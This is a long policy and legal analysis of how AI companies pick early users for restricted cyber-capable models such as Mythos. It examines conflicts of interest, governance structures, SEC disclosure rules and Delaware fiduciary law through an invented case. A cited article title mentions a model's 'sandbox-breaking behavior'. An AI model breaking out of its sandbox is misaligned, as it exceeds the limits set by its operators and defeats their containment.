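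Later releases added more routes. Organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, released in November, through the cyber programme or a similar one for life sciences. Enterprise customers could use it in Claude Security without joining either programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic offered it to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

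### What the companies publish about their choices

The table compares what the two companies have published about five rounds of selection. A safeguard marked "Not published" may still exist. For example, a reviewer at either company may well have to declare ties to applicants, or may explain a refusal by email.

| | Project Glasswing (April to June) | GPT-5.6 preview (June) | GPT-6 Astra's early users (September) | Cyber Verification Program (from October) | Daybreak Blue and Red (late November) |
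|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Broad description only | Not published | Not published | Yes, detailed by tier | Four general factors |
| Open application | Only for open-source maintainers | Not published | Not published | Yes | Yes, but only organisations can apply for Red |
| Named decision-maker | Not published | US government, by Altman's account; no official named | Not published | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier; no person named | OpenAI; no person named |
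| Published recipients | Launch partners; most others not published | Not published | Some, quoted on the launch page | Not published | Not published |
| Reasons for refusal | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Appeal | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published; can reapply after seven days | Not published |
| Conflict check | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

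Anthropic improved most on criteria and applications between April and October, but it became less open about recipients. It had named its eleven launch partners, while the members of the new programme are unknown unless they announce themselves. Anthropic has good reason to withhold the names, because a list of firms with a powerful hacking tool would help anyone trying to steal access. A company could reduce this danger by giving the full list to an outside auditor instead of publishing it.

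An applicant who forgot a certificate can reapply after seven days. But reapplying does little to protect against a reviewer who favours a competitor, because Anthropic does not promise that a different person will read the second application.

### The security reason and the charge of a closed club

Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos was that flaws are now much quicker to find than to fix. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 severe flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. Severe flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker with the same model could have used that time to break in. Anthropic also said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and it expected rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months.

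This is a strong argument for keeping the model from the public for a while. It also supports starting with organisations that can repair their own code, since extra reports were piling up on volunteers. But it doesn't justify giving one security vendor the model in April and its competitor in June. Anthropic could have kept the programme just as small and still published its criteria.

The critics object to the power that selection gives the companies. Axios called the two companies "kingmakers" in its headline, because cybersecurity firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent and data. It also noted that selective access lets AI companies keep hacking tools from criminals while still charging for them, when the two companies were both considering a stock market listing. Because the same decision can serve both security and sales, outsiders can't easily tell which motive decided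 a particular choice.

Leicht complained in *Cut Off*, an essay on AI policy, that security start-ups and allied governments found a small selection of US corporations on the April list. He predicted that new models would go first to the US security agencies, then to trusted American firms, and then to companies that had passed strict background checks. He expected start-ups to have to use limited products, except for a few that could afford lawyers and lobbyists to help them get approved.

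Leicht blames scarce computing power, security fears and government interference, and does not mention executives' friendships. All of his predictions could come true even if executives were scrupulously fair. A rule on personal ties would not help a European start-up that lost its place because of an export ban.

The June expansion addressed part of his criticism by adding members in more than 15 countries, and the October rules addressed more of it by letting individuals apply. Neither change can undo the head start of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had the model for roughly two months before the second group joined and six months before Anthropic took general applications.

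### What a match with former employers would prove

A list of 50 recipients would include some of the executives' former employers even if the company had chosen the names at random. The overlap would still look bad if a journalist obtained the full list.

Suppose 1,000 firms were eligible and the company's 12 executives had between them worked for 36 of those firms. A random list of 50 firms would include an average of 50 × 36 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8 former employers. About 85% of random lists would include at least one. Only about 3% would include five or more, so a list with that many would deserve an explanation.

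The figure rises if the company prefers large firms, as Anthropic did for its launch partners. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 firms are large, and 24 of the 36 former employers are among them, since big firms employ more people. The company gives 40 places to large firms and 10 to small ones, and picks at random within each group. The expected overlap is then 40 × 24 ÷ 100 = 9.6 large former employers, plus 10 × 12 ÷ 900, or about 0.1, small ones. Nearly ten former employers would be on the list without any favouritism. If an executive then added one old employer as a favour, the count would rise from about ten to eleven, and nobody could tell.

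The count would be more informative with a comparison group. A company could publish the approval rate for applicants its staff had recommended next to the rate for everyone else. If employees had recommended 40 of 200 applicants, and the company approved 30 of those 40 but only 40 of the other 160, the rates would be 75% and 25%. The company would need to explain a gap that wide, whichever firms were on the list.

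A higher approval rate for recommended firms would not prove favouritism, because people tend to recommend firms they know are good. The company could test for favouritism by comparing approval rates for recommended and other applicants with the same credentials, such as small testing firms with two certified testers each. It could also compare how many flaws the approved firms found with the model. If the recommended firms found fewer than the others, despite having as much code to search, the recommendations had probably led the company to accept weaker applicants.

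Auditors compared approval rates for the UK's "priority lane" for pandemic suppliers, but no AI company appears to publish the figures needed for a similar comparison. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives approval rates in its programme rules. Both could make the comparison for applications to their current programmes if they recorded who recommended each applicant. Nobody can make it for the April Glasswing list, because most firms had no form to fill in, so there is no record of any refusal.

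## What AI companies' own policies and filings say about conflicts

Anthropic and OpenAI have published no conflict check for the people who pick early users, but general company rules on conflicts of interest may still apply to them. Some of those rules appear in securities filings and mostly cover directors, senior executives and their families. Others are in codes of conduct for all staff. The rules in securities filings would rarely make an executive declare a friendship, or leave the decision to someone else, before the friend's firm got early access, but Google's code of conduct probably would.

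### Anthropic's filing and its related persons

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, published its filing on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

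US rules require such a filing to describe the company's larger dealings with related persons and its policy for approving them. A policy limited to related persons would cover some personal ties and miss others that are just as close. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, and a former roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. Karnofsky's job is the kind of dealing the rules cover because he is immediate family of both executives. The rules would not cover it if he were only Dario's former roommate.

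The marriage does not show that Karnofsky was the wrong person for the job. The same line between relatives and friends would apply to early access. A related-person policy might require an independent director to review a brother-in-law's request for an unreleased model, but not a former roommate's.

Rules for ordinary staff usually belong in a code of conduct, which Nasdaq requires its listed companies to publish. A company does not have to attach its code to a registration statement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, described the 33 exhibits that came with Anthropic's filing. The exhibits he named include the charter, equity plans, severance terms and two office leases, but no code. The code matters more than the related-person policy for most access decisions, because a researcher or product manager may choose the testers, and a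 policy on directors and top executives would not apply to either.

Under one of the exhibits, Anthropic is giving its employees, other than the founders, a special class of stock that carries votes on a few matters but has no financial value. Rijo reported that holders lose it if they go to work for a rival. That keeps competitors from voting, but it would not affect a vice-president who gave early access to a customer, or to a venture fund's start-ups, in the hope of a job there.

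### Who could overrule a founder

A founder who withdraws from a decision because of a conflict of interest has to hand it to someone without the same conflict. Anthropic's structure makes that difficult, because the seven people with the most power over the company have known each other for years.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Founder LLC, which belongs to the co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors. The first confidential draft had no such share, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so Anthropic added it while the SEC was reviewing the filing.

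The seven founders decide by majority how Founder LLC votes its share, so four are normally enough and Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If there is no majority, Founder LLC generally votes the share in proportion to ordinary shareholders' votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which reads like a machine translation but agrees with The Legal 500 on this point. The founders' control starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking the share back without payment.

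Spreading the vote over seven people protects the company from one person's whims, but much less from a loyalty that several of them share. All seven left OpenAI in 2020, and some had met years before that, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If a former OpenAI colleague started a security firm and asked Dario Amodei for an unreleased model, Amodei could recuse himself and pass the request to another founder. That founder would probably have worked with the same person, so the company would have followed a recusal rule without finding a disinterested decision-maker.

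Anthropic's board has seven seats, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news story and so a weaker source than the filing. The trust elects three directors, and shareholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal. Head Topics expects the founders to control that committee.

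Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates. Anthropic is exempt as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). She is the chief executive's sister and also chairs the board. At many companies, this committee also reviews directors' outside interests. If Anthropic's does, a director who wanted to report that the chief executive had favoured a friend might have to report it to a committee that includes his sister.

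Anthropic has not used the exemption everywhere. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The audit committee is the better place for a complaint about access, since Nasdaq requires either that committee or another independent group of directors to review dealings with related persons. But "independent" mostly means that a director does not work for the company, receive large payments from it or have close family there, so an independent director can still be an old friend of the chief executive. The committee also could not review a list of testers unless someone sent it one, and nobody is required to report access given to someone who is only an executive's friend.

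Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee might seem a natural choice to decide who gets a dangerous model, but Narasimhan would have a conflict if Novartis applied. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 through a life sciences programme, and a drug company is an obvious candidate for it. Narasimhan could easily declare the application and recuse himself, but only Liddell would then be left to decide.

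Investors on the board raise a similar problem. In May 2026 Anthropic's directors included Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, a venture firm that had invested in the company, according to Palazzolo's leadership chart, *Anthropic*. Reid Hoffman was in a similar position as an OpenAI director whose firm also backed start-ups that might buy OpenAI's models. A related-person policy might cover a start-up in which Razavi herself had a large stake, but it would be less likely to cover one whose founder she only hoped to invest in the following year.

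### What the trust can and cannot check

Anthropic's trustees have the best claim to be disinterested. An unnamed person told the reporter Cory Weinberg that they hold no shares and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. They often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee. The trust is meant to have five members.

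However, the arrangements protect only against financial conflicts, and Anthropic describes them as designed to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest". A trustee with no shares may still have friends at a think tank or health charity that would like early access to a model, because the trustees come from fields such as global health and national security, where such organisations are common. The trust also has little occasion to check access decisions, because it appoints directors and gives advice but does not run the company. A trustee would learn that a friend's organisation was on a list of testers only if a director or employee raised it.

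Others doubt the trust's power for broader reasons. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the reporters behind the Head Topics story that it had only limited power to hold Anthropic to account on matters such as safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also complained that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A good governance body is what the company needs to handle conflicts of interest, as long as someone gives it the facts about them.

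Anthropic warned investors that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. It also said that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Both warnings are about the company putting its mission ahead of profit, so they would be little help to an investor who lost money because an executive had favoured a friend.

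The founders' own shareholdings give them only a small financial reason to avoid favouritism. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, including some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that he votes for others. At the offering price of $83, each holding is worth about $20 billion, or roughly 1.3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. If favouring a friend's firm cost Anthropic $10 million in lost business, each founder's stake would fall by about $130,000. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to about $27,000, while the friend's firm might gain millions.

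### Lenders and suppliers on the early list

The filing discloses much more about company-level ties. Several firms that supply Anthropic with computing power also lend it money or buy its shares, and some of them were among the first to get Mythos Preview.

The clearest example is Broadcom, which agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash for chip rent, at a normal interest rate of 9% a year, Rijo reported. Broadcom was also one of the eleven outside launch partners of Project Glasswing. The debt agreement's effective date is 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic announced Glasswing. However, according to The Legal 500, the companies signed it during the SEC's review, which began in June, so they may have settled the terms after the effective date.

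Amazon and Google were also launch partners. Rijo found that Anthropic must meet revenue targets to receive some of Google's $30 billion, and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Anthropic redacted the targets and many prices. Comparing the exhibits with the Glasswing list shows that Anthropic depended heavily on at least three of the firms it let in first.

None of this shows that Anthropic traded access for money, since a programme to protect critical software would probably have included all three anyway. Executives also didn't have to declare the ties, because everyone involved in the choice would have known about them. The danger is that an employee who knows how much the company owes a supplier never asks whether another firm should get access first.

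Anthropic has limited its strategic business partners' influence: they mainly hold a class of stock with no vote on ordinary matters, so they cannot use their shares to elect a friendlier director. But a lender with $42 billion at stake can get the company's attention without a vote. A rule for company-level ties would therefore have to govern the selection itself, for instance by requiring staff to score a supplier against the same criteria as its competitors. Anthropic's October criteria could partly serve this purpose for security firms if its reviewers also applied them to suppliers.

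### OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta

OpenAI also filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, but confidentially, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reported that OpenAI was not expected to list before 2027. Outsiders can read Anthropic's account of its dealings with directors and executives, but not OpenAI's until it files publicly.

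A public filing by OpenAI would probably help reveal any conflict involving its chairman, Bret Taylor, who also runs Sierra, an OpenAI customer. As a director, Taylor is a related person, so OpenAI would have to disclose Sierra's purchases if they were large enough. Investors could then see whether the amount had jumped after a new model came out, but the filing would not necessarily include the date Sierra first got that model.

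OpenAI has a conflict-of-interest policy, and Taylor has promised to stay out of decisions where his two roles overlap. His promise covers only one director and one company, so it would not apply to an OpenAI research head who wants to invite a friend's start-up to test a model. The research head might not consider the friendship a conflict. To cover that case, the policy would have to name friends, or at least define personal interest broadly enough to include them.

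Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models, through its parent company, SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June, after giving Musk shares with extra votes. He also runs the carmaker Tesla. If xAI gave Tesla a model before other carmakers, the tie would be on the public record. Related-person rules could cover that deal because Musk is an executive at both companies, but they would not cover a deal with a carmaker run by a friend of his.

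Recusal is also harder to arrange where one person has so much power than at Anthropic, where the founders at least have to persuade one another. An xAI manager who took over a decision about Tesla would still work for Musk. Mark Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta, where he has more than half the votes but less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg.

### Google's rule on friends

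Google, whose DeepMind unit builds the Gemini models, includes friendships in its conflict-of-interest rules. Under the 2024 version of its code of conduct, a conflict can arise from a benefit to an employee's friends, as well as to the employee or their family. Under the code, staff should avoid taking part in decisions about Google's business relationships with relatives, partners or close friends. Staff already involved in such a relationship should discuss it with their manager and the company's ethics team.

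Google's code also bars employees from using the company's products, internal tools or information to give an improper benefit to someone they know. An unreleased model is a Google product, so this rule could apply even if no money changed hands and the friend's firm never became a customer. The code separately restricts gifts, which would cover a free trip that a start-up offered an executive shortly before the list of testers closed.

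Suppose a product lead at DeepMind wants to add her former flatmate's company to a list of ten early users. On a fair reading of the code, she should tell her manager about the friendship and let someone else decide. If she kept quiet and DeepMind later found out, it could discipline her for breaking the rule without proving that the flatmate's company was worse than the others.

The rule still leaves a good deal to her judgement, since she has to decide whether the flatmate is a close friend or just someone she used to know. A former employer is not a friend in the ordinary sense. Her manager may know the flatmate too. Because conversations with an ethics team are private, outsiders such as a rejected start-up could not find out whether anyone had declared a tie to the firm that got the place. Even so, the code is clear enough for an honest executive to follow, and its coverage of friendship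 removes one excuse for a dishonest one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it.

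An internal control is a procedure that catches mistakes and abuse, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. A company could likewise require two people from different teams to approve each early-access recipient. An external auditor could then check a sample of decisions and report to a board committee. This would make favouritism riskier, because an executive would have to persuade a colleague and leave a record.

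But the accord does not require executives to declare friendships, and an auditor can only test whether staff followed the company's existing rules. If a company gave 50 firms early access and required a director of product to approve each one, the auditor might find 50 signatures and report that the control worked. The auditor would have no reason to ask whether the director had once shared a flat with one of the firms' founders, unless the approval form had a box for personal ties and the director had left it blank.

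## What company and securities law would catch

Unlike the White House accord, company and securities law is binding, so an executive who favours a friend's firm could in theory face a lawsuit or an SEC investigation. But these laws mostly deal with executives who profit from a decision, or whose close family does. An executive who helps a former employer purely out of loyalty would probably have nothing to report.

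An invented case shows where the line falls. The head of product at an AI company used to work for a software firm. Her present company is incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, and listed on Nasdaq. She gives her old firm an unreleased model six weeks before its competitors get it, along with $150,000 in free credits, and passes over a better-qualified rival. She makes the decision alone and mentions the connection to nobody. Her link to the firm could take four forms:

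- No stake: she sold her shares when she left and does not plan to go back.
- Shares: she still owns $2 million of the firm's shares.
- Marriage: her husband is an officer of the firm.
- Hope: she would like to return one day as its chief executive, but nobody has offered her the job.

### What the SEC's disclosure rule covers

Item 404, the SEC's rule on related persons, requires a listed company to describe any transaction worth more than $120,000 in which a related person has a direct or indirect material interest. The company must name the person, explain the interest and estimate its dollar value, according to the rule's text in the US government's online regulations (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*).

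The head of product is probably an executive officer, since that category includes people who run a main part of the business. The $150,000 in credits is above the threshold, and the definition of a transaction is broad enough to include a gift. Splitting the gift into three $50,000 grants would not avoid the rule, because a series of similar transactions counts as one. But the six weeks of early access have no price. If she gave the firm early access but no credits, her company could argue that the amount involved was zero, even though the head start might be worth far more than $150,000. The company might also try to value the credits at the cost of the computing instead of the list price. If that cost was $60,000, the gift would fall below the threshold.

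If she has no stake, the company has nothing to disclose. She is a related person, but her former job gives her no interest in the transaction, and the definition of a related person does not cover former employers.

The company would often not have to disclose her $2 million of shares either. Under the rule's instructions, a shareholding alone does not count as an indirect material interest if she and the company's other related persons together own less than 10% of the firm. If the firm is worth $500 million, her stake is 0.4% and the company can leave it out. Her stake alone reaches 10% only if the firm is worth $20 million or less, and the company then has to judge whether her interest is material.

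The exemption counts the shares of all related persons together. Suppose the firm is worth $40 million, so that she owns 5%, and one of the AI company's directors owns another 6%. Together they own 11%, so neither can rely on the exemption. If the former employer is a partnership, as some law firms and trading firms are, the exemption covers only a limited partner who holds no other position there, and again only if related persons together have less than 10%.

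Her husband is also a related person because the definition includes spouses. The instructions exempt someone whose only link to the other firm is a seat on its board, but do not exempt its officers. The AI company would therefore have to decide whether he has a material interest in the gift. If he is the firm's chief executive and his bonus depends on the product it is building with the model, he probably does. If he is its head of personnel on a fixed salary, the company could reasonably decide that he does not.

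The company could not avoid the question by calling the gift ordinary business. SEC staff once let companies leave out routine dealings with a firm linked to a director if the dealings were small enough and gave the director no special benefit. *New SEC interps regarding Reg S-K, Item 404*, a note by the law firm Cooley, reported that this interpretation no longer applied after the SEC rewrote the rule.

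The definition of family also includes anyone who shares an executive's household, such as an unmarried partner or flatmate, but not tenants or employees.

A hope of returning is not an interest either. The rule covers an interest that a related person "will have", so a signed contract to become the firm's chief executive might count, but an informal conversation about the job would not.

A company may still have to disclose a gift it made before listing. The SEC (2007) confirmed in staff guidance that Item 404 applies to the filing for an initial public offering, and the rule requires that filing to cover the last fiscal year and the two before it. So a company that filed in early 2029 would have to include its dealings in 2026. This could matter for OpenAI, which has filed only confidentially.

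The SEC does enforce the rule, and around 2023 it brought several cases over poor disclosure of related-party transactions, including one against the ride-hailing company Lyft, according to Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024). But the rule only requires disclosure. If the AI company fully reported the gift to the husband's firm, it would comply with Item 404 even if the firm was the worst candidate on the list.

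### Nasdaq's review and the company's own code

Nasdaq requires independent review of related-party transactions as the SEC defines them in Item 404, so the audit committee has no duty to review a gift that falls outside that definition.

Even when the committee reviews a gift, its approval is not required. Posner's *SEC approves Nasdaq rule modification re approval of related-party transactions* reports that Nasdaq dropped an earlier approval requirement and kept only "appropriate review and oversight". The directors could read about the $150,000 for the husband's firm, ask a few questions and let it stand without approving it.

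The SEC's code-of-ethics rule, Item 406, requires a company only to disclose whether it has a code for its chief executive and top finance officers and, if not, to explain why. Nasdaq goes further and requires a code that covers every director, officer and employee. But each company writes its own code, so whether it would stop the head of product from favouring their own network depends on the wording.

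A code like Google's, which covers close friends as well as relatives, would catch the gift to her husband's firm and probably the gift to a firm she owns shares in. It might not catch a gift to an old employer where she has no close friends left. A company could fix this by adding one sentence to its code, for example one requiring staff to declare any employer from the past five years before they take part in a decision about it.

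### Loyalty under Delaware law

Under Delaware law, an officer owes the company a duty of loyalty, which requires her to use her position for its benefit and not for her own or someone else's. This duty is much wider than Item 404 because it has no dollar threshold and no fixed list of relatives.

A recent case shows how the state's Court of Chancery, which hears most such disputes, decides whether a tie matters. In Dodiya v. Franklin, a shareholder challenged the 2024 sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners, to a company controlled by the father of its former chief executive. In the opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *Seetal Dodiya v. Michael E. Franklin* (2026), the judge ruled only on whether the case could proceed, and so had to accept the shareholder's well-pleaded allegations as true, though nobody has yet proved them.

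An executive can breach the duty of loyalty without making any money from it. The court described bad faith as including action "with a purpose contrary to the corporation's interests". The head of product could therefore breach her duty, even with no stake in her old firm, if she chose it to thank her former boss while knowing that the rival would be a better tester. But a claimant would need evidence such as a message in which she admitted this. Without it, she would appear to have picked a firm she knew well, and judges usually presume that business decisions are honest.

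Her former job would not be enough to overcome that presumption. Ira Lamel, a Whole Earth director, had earned at least $12 million working for the company's executive chairman, Irwin Simon, at another business. The court still treated Lamel as independent because that relationship had ended ten years before the sale. The head of product's former job ended only last year, so it would be a closer tie than Lamel's, but Delaware courts have consistently wanted more than a previous business relationship.

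If she owns shares in the firm, the amount that matters is her potential gain from the favour. If early access raised the firm's value by 5%, her $2 million stake would grow by $100,000. The Dodiya opinion cites an earlier case in which a $75,000 consulting contract was enough for the court to question a director's objectivity. A wealthy executive could still argue that $100,000 makes no difference to her, since the test is whether the benefit is material to the person concerned.

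A court would find her marriage much easier to weigh. The judge wrote that Michael Franklin, the former chief executive of Whole Earth, "plainly lacks independence" from his father, and did not need evidence of how well they got on. A judge would very likely take the same view of a wife and husband.

Delaware courts sometimes also consider hopes of future benefits, but they look for a pattern. In an earlier case discussed in the Dodiya opinion, the court accepted that directors who had received seats on at least five other boards from the same sponsor might expect more. In Dodiya, one director had received a single board seat from the buyer's owner and had joined him in one failed venture, and the judge did not consider that enough. A head of product who had already left and rejoined her old firm twice would be in a weaker position than one who only hoped to go back.

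### Unreleased models as confidential information

Officers also breach their duty of loyalty if they use the company's secrets to help someone else at its expense. According to the complaint in Dodiya, Michael Franklin secretly sent his father's investment firm a valuation of Whole Earth ten days after he became its interim chief executive. The valuation put the shares at $9.73 when they were trading at $3.84. The father's side then bought nearly $10 million of shares and later offered to buy the whole company.

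Franklin recused himself when the offer reached the board, but the judge let the claim against him go ahead because recusal in June could not undo leaks between January and March. The same would apply to an AI executive who told a friend's start-up about a coming model in spring and then sat out the summer meeting to choose testers.

The board also failed to enforce the recusal. Although it knew about the leak and Franklin had refused to promise in writing not to share more, it later sent him confidential papers about the sale and let him attend a meeting that discussed it. For recusal to work, someone must check what the recused person can still read, which at an AI company would include shared folders and chat channels about the launch.

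The head of product has a defence that Franklin lacked, because choosing early users is part of her job. Her old firm would sign the usual non-disclosure agreement and get the model in the same way as the other early users. A claimant would have to show that she misused her authority, which again means proving her motive. Her defence would be weaker if she also told the firm which of its competitors were testing the model, since nobody had authorised her to share that.

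A firm that receives secrets can also be liable. Delaware's Court of Chancery found that a founder and his nephews had breached their duties as employees by taking confidential information from the business that had bought theirs. It awarded $24.2 million in disgorgement (gains they had to hand over) and $0.9 million for lost profits. A competitor and an intellectual property firm that had helped them were liable too. But that case involved people who had taken the information, and a start-up that simply accepted an invitation from an executive with the power to invite it would be much safer.

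### When approval by the board protects the executive

Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) made it easier for companies to protect decisions that involve a conflict of interest. It rewrote section 144 of the state's company law, which can now give an executive a safe harbour against claims for damages if disinterested directors approve the deal after learning the material facts, if disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed vote, or if the deal is fair to the company and its shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the changes in February 2026, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported.

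Section 144 covers deals with any firm in which an officer is a shareholder, partner, director or officer, or has a financial interest. Owning one share is enough, so the $2 million stake brings the gift within the section even when Item 404 does not require disclosure. It is less clear whether her husband's job would count, because the section refers to the officer's own position or financial interest, though a court might decide that she shares in his pay. If she had no stake, or only hoped to return, she would have no safe harbour, and anyone suing her would have to rely on the ordinary duty of loyalty.

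Boards do not usually vote on who tests a model, so in the version with shares she would probably have to rely on fairness. She could show that other firms of the same size got the same credits and the same six weeks, and that her old firm sent back useful reports. This would be easier if she had kept records of how she treated every applicant.

If she brought the decision to the board, the directors would have to take her conflict seriously. In Dodiya, a majority of disinterested directors had approved the sale, but the judge found it conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent in giving Franklin access to confidential papers, so the safe harbour was unavailable at that stage. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* (2026), a law firm's review of the rulings so far, concluded that the safe harbour is powerful but does not excuse a reckless process.

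The 2025 law also makes it harder to argue that a director is too close to an executive. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence standards, courts presume the director is disinterested, and only substantial and specific facts can rebut that presumption. An audit committee member who plays golf with the head of product would therefore almost certainly count as disinterested.

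A subordinate's approval would protect the head of product much less. One Whole Earth director still worked for Simon at another company, and the court accepted that she could not be independent of him. But it dismissed the claim against her, partly because nothing suggested that she had known about a secret $1.4 million consulting contract he had negotiated with the buyer. Likewise, if the head of product asked a junior manager to sign the form for her old firm, the manager would not be independent of her, but would not be disloyal without knowing about the connection.

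### The duty to monitor

Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, and must not ignore warnings. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. The AI company's chief operating officer could therefore be at risk of liability if three employees had told him that the head of product was favouring her old firm and he had deliberately done nothing.

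This duty is unlikely to help against a single favour, because a claimant must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Whole Earth's five outside directors knew about a leak and let the leaker back into a meeting on the sale, yet the court dismissed the claims against them. Most cases concern breaches of the law, such as ignored safety rules or bribery, so an officer who overlooks a breach of the company's access policy is less likely to face a claim.

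### Insider trading

Insider-trading law would apply only if someone traded shares, so it would not stop the head of product from giving her old firm early access to help it build a better product. If she bought more of the firm's shares because she knew it was about to get the model, she would probably be misusing information that belonged to her employer.

She could also be liable if she passed on information and someone else traded on it. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in Dirks v. SEC (1983), the person who gives the tip must benefit personally, but a gift of information to a friend or relative who trades can count as a benefit. Early access to a model like Mythos would create a serious risk of this, since news of its existence moved the share prices of several security companies. If her husband sold shares in a rival after seeing what the model could do, investigators would have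 a case regardless of why his firm got the model.

### The four versions compared

The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the invented case. It assumes that the head of product is an executive officer and that the credits count at their full $150,000.

| Rule | No stake | $2 million of shares | Husband is an officer | Hopes to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 404 disclosure | Not reportable | Reportable only if related persons together own at least 10% and her interest is material | Reportable if his interest is material | Not reportable without a job agreement |
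| Nasdaq review | Not required | Required only if reportable under Item 404 | Required only if reportable under Item 404 | Not required |
| Company code of conduct | Depends on the wording | Probably covered | Probably covered | Depends on the wording |
| Delaware duty of loyalty | Breach only with proof of bad faith | Possible breach if the likely gain matters to her | Strongest case | Weak without evidence such as job talks |
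| Misuse of confidential information | Only if she misused her authority | Same, with a clearer motive | Same, with a clearer motive | Same, but the motive is hard to prove |
| Section 144 safe harbours | Do not apply | Available | Arguable | Do not apply |
| Duty to monitor | Only if others ignored warnings in bad faith | Same | Same | Same |
| Insider trading | Only if someone trades | Only if someone trades | Only if someone trades | Only if someone trades |

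If an executive has no stake in her former employer and no family tie to it, giving it early access is not a reportable transaction under Item 404, and Nasdaq does not require a review. The company's code might not mention former employers. The duty of loyalty applies in principle, but a claimant would have to prove what the executive was thinking. The same is true if she hopes to return to the firm, although she then has a private reason to favour it.

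The favour could do just as much harm in every version. If the rival would have found 300 flaws with the model and her old firm found 100, the AI company lost the same amount of testing whether or not she was married to one of its officers.

### Who could bring a case

The company is in the strongest position to act, because the head of product owes her duty to it. Its board could dismiss her, sue her or do nothing.

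Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, but they generally have to persuade a court first that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue. Any damages would go to the company. If the company lost $150,000 in credits and some testing because of the favour, legal fees could easily exceed the value of the claim.

Shareholders would also have trouble finding out about the favour. Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, but the 2025 law limited those records mainly to formal documents such as board minutes, papers given to the board, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. They don't include a list of testers that never went to the board. To get that list, a shareholder would have to show a compelling need and clear and convincing evidence that it was essential. If the company sent the list to its board every quarter, shareholders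 could ask for it much more easily.

The SEC could act over a missing disclosure or an illegal trade, and Nasdaq could act against a company that broke its listing rules. Neither has a rule against favouring a former employer as such.

The rival that lost its place would have the most reason to complain but little standing to sue, because the executive owed it no duty. Competition law might help if the AI company dominated its market. EU law, for example, forbids a dominant company from putting some customers at a disadvantage by treating equivalent deals differently. The rival would not have to prove that the executive favoured a friend, but it would have to prove dominance, which is difficult while several companies sell models of similar ability.

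### How control by founders changes the odds

Most of these rules still apply at a controlled company, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes, or Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules, but they must still review related-party transactions and have a code of conduct. Delaware's duty of loyalty also stays the same.

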